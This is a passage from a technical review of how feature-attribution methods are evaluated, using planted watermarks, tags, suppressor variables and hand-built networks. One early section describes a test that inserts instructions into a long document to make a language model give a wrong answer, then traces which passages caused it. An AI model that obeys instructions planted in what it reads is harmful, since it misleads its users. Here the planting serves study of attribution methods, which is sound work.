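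### Several copies of the same evidence

*TracLLM* (2025) tests attribution on much longer inputs. In five random places in a long document, it inserts an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. It then divides the document into 100-word passages and uses each method to pick the five most responsible for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of those five that contained the instruction, for Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia texts averaging about 11,000 words.

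| Method | Precision |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.06 |
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.72 |
| Test each passage alone | 0.94 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 |

The gradient norm did about as well as choosing passages at random. Removing one passage at a time failed because four copies of the instruction remained, another case of redundant features. Testing each passage alone worked because any one copy was enough. In another experiment, where the wrong answer required two planted passages together, testing passages alone found only 14% of them. TracLLM, which scores groups of passages and combines several methods, found 95%. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, report that redundancy also makes it harder to trace a model's answer to the training documents behind it.

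In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) joined an irrelevant story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. Their measure adds up the attribution on the relevant words in the science passage and subtracts the attribution on the whole story. On four language models, integrated gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41, ContextCite (a relative of LIME) between −0.09 and −0.18, and HETA between 4.25 and 5.10.

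These numbers are hard to interpret. The attributions add up to 1, so the measure as defined cannot exceed 1. A negative score may be no worse than chance. In the paper's example, the story has 15 words and the science passage has 13. If three of those 13 were relevant, a map that scored every word equally would get −0.43. The example question asks where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place, which a model might know without reading the passage.

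### Whether the rankings carry over

The gradient norm was the best method for BERT and usually the best gradient method for short examples in a prompt, but it was no better than chance on long documents. One likely reason is that a passage's score is the sum of its tokens' norms. Norms are never negative, so the noise from a hundred words adds up and can hide a few important ones. LIME was more reliable with planted tokens, actors' names and repeated instructions, although it was rarely the best.

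Integrated gradients did well on the LSTM but was seldom the best choice for transformers. However, its results depend heavily on the baseline, and the best baseline varies by model. A mask token usually worked best for BERT, but Ye and colleagues' models had no mask token. In their smallest model, a baseline of zeros worked better than one of padding.

Bastings and colleagues therefore recommend that developers plant the kind of shortcut they suspect in their own type of model and choose the attribution method that finds it. Developers can do this only if they already suspect a particular kind of shortcut, and a method that reliably finds single words may miss a shortcut that depends on two words.

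## When nobody knows what was planted: detecting unknown signals, and tests with people

In every test so far, the experimenter stamped the watermark or inserted the word, and so knows which inputs contain it and where to measure. The developer of a real model has attribution maps but doesn't know which signals to look for.

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a finished network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag that appears in some of the images, but the engineer doesn't know this. She can discover the problem from attribution maps in two ways. She may come across an image with a tag, see that the map highlights it, and realise that a tag should not matter. This works only if the map explains the class that the tag goes with.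 Or she may notice something odd about the maps for images without a tag. If she already suspected the tag, she could collect tagged images, compute maps for the right class and check whether they highlight it.

Saliency maps have exposed visible shortcuts in medical networks, but experts have to go through large sets of maps by hand to find them, as *RoentMod* (2025) points out. A shortcut that changes position from image to image is even harder to spot one map at a time.

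### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues planted three signals, one at a time: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blur over the background. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of growth, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They paired each signal with a single class. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

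To check that a network relied on a signal, they took images that lacked the signal and that the network assigned to some other class. They added the signal and counted how often the answer switched to the signal's class. If $x_c$ is the image $x$ with signal $c$ added, and $j$ is the class that goes with the signal, the spurious score of a network $f$ is

$$\mathrm{SC}(f) = P\big(f(x_c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

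They called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

A high score is good evidence that the network relies on the signal, because the signal is the only difference between the two versions of each image. But the network may also use the bones, so a map that highlights both may be correct, as with the dogs and birds.

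The team then compared maps from spurious and normal networks in four ways:

- The known-signal measure compares the spurious network's map of a tagged image with a mask that gives all the importance to the tag. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the two networks' maps of an untagged image. If they look alike, someone who has only untagged images has nothing to go on, so a low score is good.
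- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of a tagged image. A low score is good.
- A variant compares the normal network's map of a tagged image with the tag-only mask. A low score is good here too.

All four use the structural similarity index. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
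|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can find a tag when someone knows to look for it. Guided backpropagation was best at this, but it also had the worst false-alarm scores. With blur, the known-signal scores dropped to 0.21 or less, which fits Zhou and colleagues' weak results with alterations other than a watermark.

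The evidence on blur is less clear than the table suggests. The paper's appendix contains a second set of figures that seems to describe the same comparison between the spurious network's maps and the correct mask. For the tag, these figures are close to the ones above. For blur, they are 0.70, 0.84, 0.49 and 0.92, which would mean the methods found the blur about as well as the tag. If the two sets measure the same thing, one of them must be wrong.

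### Reading the similarity scores

As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat a similarity score of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They justify these cutoffs by noting that two images of random noise score below 0.001.

By this rule, the cause-for-concern scores do not support very well the paper's main conclusion that the methods fail to reveal an unknown tag. That conclusion would require the two networks' maps of untagged hands to look alike, but three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so their maps were only weakly similar. The pattern was the same for knees (0.32 to 0.35) and dogs (0.39 to 0.42). Only guided backpropagation produced similar maps for both networks.

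A low score doesn't prove that the methods work, either. Two normal networks that started from different random weights might also produce maps that look only weakly alike, and none of the four measures includes that comparison. Comparing maps also requires both networks, and the engineer has only one. She would have to recognise that its maps are strange without seeing normal ones.

The false-alarm scores have a different weakness, which comes from the formula. For two small patches $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, the index is

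$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

and the score for the whole image is the average over all patches. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. If both patches are almost black, little but the constants remains and the score is close to 1. The mask for a small tag is black nearly everywhere, so a dim map can resemble it without highlighting the tag at all. A score of 0.56 for the normal network is therefore not proof of a false alarm.

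It is safer to compare each method's scores on the two networks. On the hands, similarity to the tag-only mask was 0.09 to 0.21 higher for the network that relied on the tag, and integrated gradients had the largest gap. On the dog photographs, the gap nearly vanished. The plain gradient scored 0.71 for the spurious network and 0.76 for the normal one, so its maps matched the mask slightly better when the network did not rely on the tag.

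Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested the measures on artificial maps. Some were ideal maps, which highlighted a planted stripe only for networks that relied on it, and others were pure noise. The scores alone could not distinguish a perfect method from a useless one. The known-signal score was 1.000 for the ideal maps and 0.965 for the noise, and the cause-for-concern score was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise.

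These results also undermine the rule of thumb, which assumes that an unrelated image scores close to zero. The discrepancy is probably due to scale, because the formula gives almost 1 for any pattern if the values in a map are small compared with the constants. A similarity of 0.37 can therefore mean different things in different studies.

Clark and colleagues provide better evidence for false alarms. Using cat and dog photographs, they measured importance inside the watermark directly, and found it was higher for networks that had never seen a watermark in training than for networks that had learned to rely on it. They relate this to a famous success from 2019, when Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation on a classifier of horses and cars. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark that turned out to be more common in one class. The same method, with the same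 settings, was among the five that failed Clark and colleagues' test. The 2019 discovery may still have been correct, but the map alone was not enough to establish it.

A false alarm can still be useful to someone who doesn't already suspect a signal. If a map highlights a watermark, they can remove the watermark and see whether the prediction changes. It is worse if the map never highlights the signal.

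### What people did with the maps

Similarity scores are weak evidence of whether a person would catch the fault, so Adebayo's teams also ran two studies with people. In the first, which accompanied the 2020 experiment with dogs on bamboo and birds on sky, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the network's predictions and its attribution maps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

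| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most people who rated the second network said its maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Some of them still recommended it, and as a group they rejected it less firmly than the network trained with wrong labels. They judged that network mostly by its predictions, which they could see were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a method may point to the right place without leading people to the right decision. They also acknowledged that testers who know dog breeds can check the predictions, and that people might depend more on the maps in a field they do not know.

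Everyone in that study saw maps, so we cannot tell how people would have rated the networks without them. The 2022 study added a control group that saw only the predictions. It recruited 200 people, of whom 51 were machine learning researchers or practitioners and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. They rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale, this time for deployment. Adebayo and colleagues warned one group, but not the other, that the network might rely on spurious signals.

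Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores (which measure how much a named concept matters to a class), the training images that most influenced a prediction, or no explanation. The table gives the median ratings again.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
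| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the spurious network. The three groups that saw an explanation each gave it a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the control group, and the paper marks all three differences as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so at least half of the people in each explanation group did not reject the faulty network. Those who saw influential training images also gave the normal network a median of 3, which suggests that this explanation made them doubt both networks equally.

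When warned what kind of fault to look for, only the TCAV users rejected the network. The SmoothGrad users stayed at 3, even though the maps can highlight a tag. One possible reason is that TCAV gives a suspected signal its own score, whereas SmoothGrad users have to judge how bright a patch of the map is compared with the rest.

TCAV can do this only for a concept that somebody has thought of. Adebayo and colleagues tested it on the hand X-rays with six concepts that a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks. This is only weak evidence that the scores were the same, but it gives no reason to think that an engineer who tested only medical concepts would learn about the tag. TCAV found the tag and the stripes when the team tested each as a concept, but it did poorly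 on blur even when tested this way.

The user studies are the stronger evidence that attribution maps are poor at exposing unknown signals. They have limits too, since the participants were not the people who would approve a medical network and the 2022 study tested only one attribution method. But their results agree with those of Kim and colleagues, whose participants could not tell from a map whether a network used the picture or the caption.

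### Letting a classifier read the maps

People may fail to detect a fault because the maps contain no trace of it, or because they cannot see the trace. Cardozo and colleagues separated these possibilities by replacing the person with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds of network apart using explanations from 70 of each, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and 50% means that the classifier found nothing in the explanations to distinguish the two kinds.

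The name comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as it could be, its average loss in bits is

$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{normal}}, P_{\text{spurious}})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two collections of explanations are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fell short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. Unlike the similarity scores, accuracy exposed the useless method at once. On the artificial maps, the classifier was right 82% of the time with the ideal maps and 51% of the time with noise.

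They then tested integrated gradients on networks that classify simple flat shapes or rendered three-dimensional ones. The signals were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and faint noise over the whole image. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent. The "clean" columns cover the hardest images, which lack the signal and belong to a class that never had it.

| Signal | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, clean | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, clean |
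|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9 | 59.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Stripe | 83.1 | 68.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Noise | 71.7 | 61.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |

With the 3D shapes, the classifier was almost always right, even on clean images. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps from which a person could tell that the network had a fault. The classifier could also use influential training examples and a concept-based method, with accuracies between 57% and 89%.

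These results support taking the low cause-for-concern scores literally. Maps from spurious and normal networks can differ on images without the signal, and the difference can come from the signal.

The classifier's high accuracy doesn't show that the maps can reveal a signal nobody has thought of. The classifier learned from 140 networks whose faults Cardozo and colleagues had planted and labelled, so the signal wasn't really new to it, whereas an engineer has one network and no labels. The classifier may also have used something other than the location of the highlights. The scores from integrated gradients add up to the change in the network's output, so if the spurious networks were just more or less confident than the normal ones, the classifier could tell them apart by the brightness of their maps. Its accuracy therefore sets an upper limit on what a person might learn from the maps,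 and with current tools people may learn far less.

### Planted signals in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, considered the earlier findings inconclusive for medicine and reached a more favourable result. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area that covered the bottom of the image. The signal appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart and in none of the others. The test images contained the signal in the same proportion, so accuracy rose with reliance on the signal and could not reveal the problem.

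Their main measure is the fraction of the signal's pixels that are among the map's highest-scoring tenth. It should be near zero when the training data had no signal and should grow as the signal becomes more common. A second measure is whether the map changes when the signal changes the prediction.

Of the five methods tested on an ordinary ResNet-50, SHAP did best. It was very good at finding the tag but struggled with the bright lines. This version of SHAP scores whole patches of the image, and a patch can cover a compact tag more easily than a long thin line. The gradient-based methods did poorly, and guided backpropagation gave the signal about the same importance whether or not the network relied on it. Attri-Net gave the most balanced results. It is a network that builds its own map for each disease and predicts from that map with a simple linear classifier.

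Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify false reliance on a signal. The experiment supports this for a signal whose position the user already knows, because the main measure is deliberately limited to the pixels that the signal covers. Nobody had to find the tag among other highlights. Sun and colleagues name tests with people as the next step.

The comparison with signal-free training is also harder to interpret than it looks. The experiment kept only images whose prediction flipped when the signal was added. Even for a network trained without the signal, then, the signal changed the prediction on these images, so a faithful map might highlight it.

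### Searching without a suspicion

A small demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) is more encouraging about clean images. It puts a white square in the top left corner of every training picture of a car and none of the cats. The trained network classifies 98% of marked test images correctly but only 63% of clean ones. On the clean images, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map falls in the empty top left corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain saliency map. Someone who knew nothing about the square would probably wonder why so many maps peaked there.

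The set-up makes this unusually easy. With two classes and a fixed position, a missing square is evidence for "cat", so the corner helps the network classify every image. In the hand X-rays, a missing tag ruled out only one of five classes. Adebayo and colleagues also did not test Grad-CAM, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the method.

The corner would stand out because many maps highlight it, and some researchers have tried to automate the comparison. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* combines the maps of a whole dataset into one summary and reports finding shortcuts that occur in only a small fraction of the images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) objects that most audits go through maps one at a time and assume that people can see the shortcut. It uses correlations between importance profiles to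 locate regions linked to a sensitive attribute. The auditor doesn't have to guess where the shortcut is, but someone still has to choose the attribute.

Other checks don't use attribution maps. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) generates altered X-rays to explain a network's diagnosis. A radiologist searched them for features that accompany a disease without being part of it, such as catheters. Three radiologists then found the same features in many of the real X-rays. Nobody had planted these signals, so this is closer to the engineer's problem than any of the experiments above. However, finding a catheter in the data doesn't prove that a particular network relies on it.

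Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, covered the clinically relevant parts of chest X-rays and found that networks could still classify the images better than chance. Such a result suggests that the networks use a shortcut, even if nobody has guessed what it is. It does not show where the shortcut is, and the outline of the covered area may itself reveal something about the disease, as the grey patches in ROAR do about the class.

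Shortcuts matter most when a network moves to a hospital where they no longer hold. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested, without a planted signal, whether saliency maps could identify the resulting mistakes. The maps changed between hospitals, but they did not show which diagnoses were wrong. For the convolutional network, the link between a plausible map and a correct answer reversed from one hospital to another. The maps failed to identify errors partly because of how some of them are calculated. In networks that average their final grid of features before classifying, the class activation map, a close relative of Grad-CAM, only spreads the class score over the image, so it cannot provide independent evidence that the score is wrong.

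## What counts as the right answer: suppressor variables and hand-built networks

Experimenters who plant a signal know what is in the data, and if they also set the network's weights, they know exactly how it computes its output. Even so, researchers disagree about which features a correct attribution map should mark. A model with two inputs is enough to show why.

### A feature that contains only noise

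The example goes back to Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In its simplest form, the features $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the label $y$ are

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad y = z$$

where $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and $\eta$ is independent noise. The best model is $f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z$, which is always right. It needs $x_2$ to remove the noise from $x_1$, but $x_2$ alone says nothing about the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. The feature $x_3$ in Hooker and colleagues' three-feature example was one too.

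Suppose the noise has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and that for one input $z = 1$ and $\eta = 3$. The input is then $(4, 3)$ and the output is 1. The gradient is the pair of weights, $(1, -1)$. Multiplying it by the input gives $(4, -3)$.

A Shapley value also needs the model's expected output when it knows only one of the features. In practice, SHAP usually fills in the missing feature with values drawn independently of the known one, and these average zero. The expected output is then 0 with no features, 4 with $x_1$, $-3$ with $x_2$ and 1 with both. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can arrive gives

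$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(-3 - 0) + (1 - 4)\big] = -3$$

SHAP's original definition instead infers the missing feature from the known one. Knowing only $x_2 = 3$ leaves the label open, so the expected output is 0. Knowing only $x_1 = 4$ makes a label of $+1$ about 71% likely, so the expected output is 0.42. This gives

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0 - 0) + (1 - 0.42)\big] = 0.29$$

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
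|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | −3 |
| Shapley value, missing feature drawn independently | 4 | −3 |
| Shapley value, missing feature inferred | 0.71 | 0.29 |

The methods give the suppressor scores that differ in size and even in sign, but none of them gives it zero. Looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't solve this problem, because if $x_2$ recorded the noise at half strength, the model would have to subtract $2x_2$, and the gradient would rank the suppressor above the only informative feature.

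Deletion tests also rate the suppressor as important. If we replace $x_2$ with its average, the model's accuracy falls from 100% to about 63%. Retraining doesn't raise it, because a new model can't do better than that with $x_1$ alone. In Hooker's example, retraining restored full accuracy, so ROAR can rate a suppressor as important in one dataset and worthless in another.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example, in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. The reading is

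$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise}$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise. A reading of 129 is average for a healthy person after a large breakfast ($C = 110$) and for a diabetic after a small one ($C = 10$). A good model therefore lowers its estimate of diabetes when $C$ is high, and Shapley values show a negative effect for carbohydrates. Someone reading them could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

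### Importance as association with the label

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, propose a rule that would exclude such scores. A feature may count as important only if it has a statistical association with the label:

$$X_j \text{ is important} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \text{ and } Y \text{ are statistically dependent}$$

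By this rule, $x_2$ must score zero. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so the rule still allows a method to give a low score to an associated feature that the model ignores.

The main argument for the rule is that people already read attribution maps this way. Wilming and colleagues imagine a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. An accurate model subtracts the sex-specific level. A clinician who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the disease, or may know that it doesn't and reject a good model.

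Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, make a similar point about a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as race. The model may use the attribute to predict job performance or to remove the attribute's influence from other features. A regulator would want to treat these cases very differently, but the attribution score doesn't distinguish them.

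They also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In the two-feature example, more noise raises $x_1$ and $x_2$ by the same amount and leaves the output unchanged. The model's output is statistically independent of $x_2$ across all the inputs it will ever receive.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores for a more general version of the example, in which the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. The gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and both forms of SHAP gave the suppressor a nonzero score whenever there was any correlation. The few methods that gave it zero all draw on the statistics of the training data. One is the activation pattern from Haufe's 2014 paper, which is the covariance of each feature with the model's output:

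$$a_j = \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, f(x))$$

In the two-feature example, this gives 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

The 2021 study had already tested many methods on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. The label affected pixels in the upper left and lower left. A distracting pattern, unrelated to the label, affected the upper left and upper right, and every pixel had random noise. The upper right therefore contained no information about the label, but a linear classifier could use it to reduce the distracting pattern's effect on the upper left.

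Wilming and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen pixel associated with the label scored higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, where guessing gives 50%. For classifiers with nearly perfect accuracy, the activation pattern and three related methods scored close to 100%. LIME and two methods that shuffle one feature at a time scored about 60%, and SHAP did moderately well. Some methods gave more importance to the upper right of the image, which contained only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contained only the signal.

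The winning methods had an advantage because they compute the kind of association that defines the correct answer. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the covariance between pixels and labels, which can be computed without a model, would be enough for an optimal map by their measures. Such a map would be the same whether a cancer detector relied on the timestamp or the tissue. Two of the winning methods also produced single-image maps that barely resembled the image and looked much like the dataset's average map.

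The rule works poorly for features that matter only in combination. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random and the label is their product, neither feature alone is associated with the label, although together they determine it. Text classifiers can learn such patterns. In Bastings and colleagues' ordered-pair shortcut, for example, the presence of either token alone does not predict the label. Under a strict reading of the rule, a map that highlighted both tokens would be wrong.

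Martin and Haufe accept that looking at one feature at a time is not enough. Their version of the Shapley value considers features together, but it treats the other features as if someone had set them by hand instead of observing them. If someone had set the glucose reading to 129, neither the reading nor the carbohydrates eaten at breakfast would carry information about diabetes, so carbohydrates score zero. The method requires a diagram of what causes what in the data, which developers working with X-rays seldom have.

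### Importance as influence on the output

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, instead treat the model as a technical system whose inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. On this view, the way to measure one input's influence is to change it and leave the others as they are.

Their example is a model that computes $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, ignoring $x_2$, on data where the two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1. For the input $(1, 1)$, if missing features are inferred from the known ones, $x_2$ gets a Shapley value of 0.25, the same as $x_1$, because knowing either feature reveals the output. If missing features are drawn independently of the known ones, $x_2$ gets zero. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the independent version, which SHAP's inventors had treated as a convenient approximation,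 is the correct one.

Wilming's rule would not catch this error, since $x_2$ may well be associated with the label. In the suppressor example, Janzing's approach supports the score of $-3$ because changing $x_2$ alone changes the output.

If the instrument that records $x_2$ breaks and returns zero, a perfect classifier's accuracy falls to 63%. The activation pattern would not have revealed this risk, because it scores $x_2$ as zero. Clark and colleagues, who generally side with Wilming, also say that changes in a suppressor can make a model fail on new data.

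The weakness of this approach is that it evaluates the model on inputs that cannot occur. Pairing $x_1 = 4$ with $x_2 = -5$ implies a label of 9, but the only labels are $+1$ and $-1$. Wilming and colleagues argue that testing a model on such inputs shows little about how it behaves in its intended use.

### Matching the definition to the purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on what the scores are for. They compared the two kinds of Shapley value on two tasks.

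The first task was to help loan applicants. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict default, then replaced up to ten of each applicant's top-ranked features with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked features with the independent version. An applicant wants to know what would change this model's prediction, so a feature that the model ignores is no help.

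In the second task, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a group that varies together and leave out the rest. The version that infers missing features recovered more of the 40 genes, because it also gives credit to genes that the model left out. This is useful to a biologist, who uses the model only to find the genes.

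The design of the loan test made its result almost certain. The test replaces features with their averages and measures the change in output, which for a linear model is almost exactly what the independent version computes. The test therefore favours one definition, much as Wilming's benchmark favours the other. Haufe and colleagues add that lowering the predicted risk need not lower the real risk of default, so this kind of score is more useful to an applicant who wants the loan approved than to one who wants to avoid default.

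The gene result doesn't support Wilming's rule either. Inferring missing features spreads credit among correlated features, but it still gave the suppressor a credit of 0.29 in the two-feature example.

Haufe's 2014 paper drew a similar distinction for brain recordings. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where a brain function originates, so a high weight on a region that only helps cancel noise could be dangerous. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs to extract the signal as accurately as possible, so the noise-cancelling channels are worth keeping.

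One can also ask both questions separately. Clark and colleagues point out that combining a trained model with a statistical test of each feature separates four cases:

| | The model uses the feature | The model does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Associated with the label** | Real evidence or a shortcut | Available but unused information |
| **Not associated by itself** | Suppressor, or part of a combination | Irrelevant |

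A scientist looking for new biological markers needs the top row, while a developer who wants to know which inputs could break the model needs the left column. Someone looking for shortcuts needs the top left cell. Most attribution methods aim to identify the left column, so when a feature scores high, the user should also check whether it predicts the label in the training data. For a word like "Posting" in the newsgroup data, counting is enough. Images are harder to check because an object's position varies between images, so it does not correspond to any fixed set of pixels.

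### Whether suppression explains the conspicuous watermark

When labels are reassigned so that a watermark determines them, an accurate network must use the watermark, and both definitions count it as important. The definitions can disagree about a watermark that appears equally often in both classes. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, such a watermark still received about twice the average importance. Networks trained on such data may have used the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting it from the fur that showed through. If so, the high scores would be correct as a measure of influence but not of association.

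Clark and colleagues wrote down in advance what different explanations would predict for their three groups of networks:

- If scores follow information about the label, they should be highest for networks trained with the watermark mainly on dogs.
- If scores follow suppression, they should be much higher for networks trained with evenly spread watermarks than for those that had never seen one.
- If scores follow novelty, they should be high only for networks that had never seen a watermark.
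- If scores follow visual salience, meaning how much something stands out, a watermark should raise them by a similar amount in every group.

The results fitted salience best. They contradicted suppression, because the watermark was scored as more important in networks that had never seen one than in networks trained with evenly spread watermarks. This difference accounted for 10% to 33% of the variation in scores between the two groups, depending on the method, so novelty also seems to have had some effect.

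The paper concludes that the visible structure of the test image drives attribution more than anything the network has learned, and that earlier successes of these methods need to be re-examined. It treats deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation, as a partial exception. In the experiment with darkened and brightened photographs, deconvolution gave extra importance to lightness only when the network had learned to use it. In the watermark experiment, it behaved like the other methods.

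The study used one type of convolutional network and left every method at its default settings. It also did not measure whether the networks subtracted the watermark, so the evidence against suppression comes only from comparing groups.

### Networks with weights set by hand

There is always some doubt about which features a trained network uses. *AttributionLab*, the 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues, removes this doubt by constructing the data and setting every weight in the network by hand. The images contain patches in several colours on a dark background, and the network has to identify the colour that covers the most pixels.

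The network recognises a colour by checking its red, green and blue values, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. The basic part is a small circuit that outputs 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big)$$

Subtracting $I_{>N}$ from $I_{>N-1}$ gives a detector $I_N$ that responds only to the number $N$. Three such detectors recognise the colour $(R, G, B)$:

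$$C(r, g, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

For each pixel and colour, the earlier layers compute a value that is 1 if all three colour values match and 0 otherwise. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour, so every pixel in a patch affects the result equally. Pixels of the chosen colour are positive evidence, and those of the other patch colours are negative evidence. One of the networks has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, about half as many weights as a small ResNet.

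A method passes the test if its $F_1$ score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is at least 0.5. Precision is Zhou and colleagues' attribution share, computed for the relevant pixels. Recall measures how fully the map covers those pixels.

| Method | Passed with | Failed with |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Signs ignored | Positive or negative evidence judged separately |
| LIME | Image patches from the SAM or Quickshift algorithm | Patches from the Felzenszwalb algorithm |
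| Integrated gradients | The true background as baseline | A black baseline |
| Occlusion | The true background as filling | Black filling |
| Grad-CAM and two mask-based methods | Positive evidence, with a blurred answer key | – |

Most of the methods could pass, but often only with the right settings. The background colour was $(20, 20, 20)$, nearly black, and using pure black as the baseline instead made integrated gradients and occlusion fail. For an ordinary photograph, there is no known true background to use as the baseline. DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often gave their scores the wrong sign, mixing up evidence for and against the class. This matters for any test that ranks features by signed score.

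Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check the deletion test. They built a second version that gives unpredictable outputs when the input contains a colour outside its design, to imitate a trained network under distribution shift. For each version, they compared the deletion test's ranking of attribution methods with the ranking from the known answer. The correlation was 0.61 for the original network and 0.47 for the unpredictable one. For the insertion test, which adds top-scored pixels instead of deleting them, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.02. This is direct evidence that distribution shift can distort such tests, although the insertion test agreed only moderately with the known answer even without it.

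Knowing every weight in a network doesn't settle which attribution scores are correct. We know both weights of $x_1 - x_2$, and the right scores for it are still disputed. *AttributionLab* assumes that scores should follow influence on the output, and it defines "removing" a pixel as painting it in the background colour. Someone who preferred a different definition of removal could reject the scores it treats as correct without disputing anything about the network.

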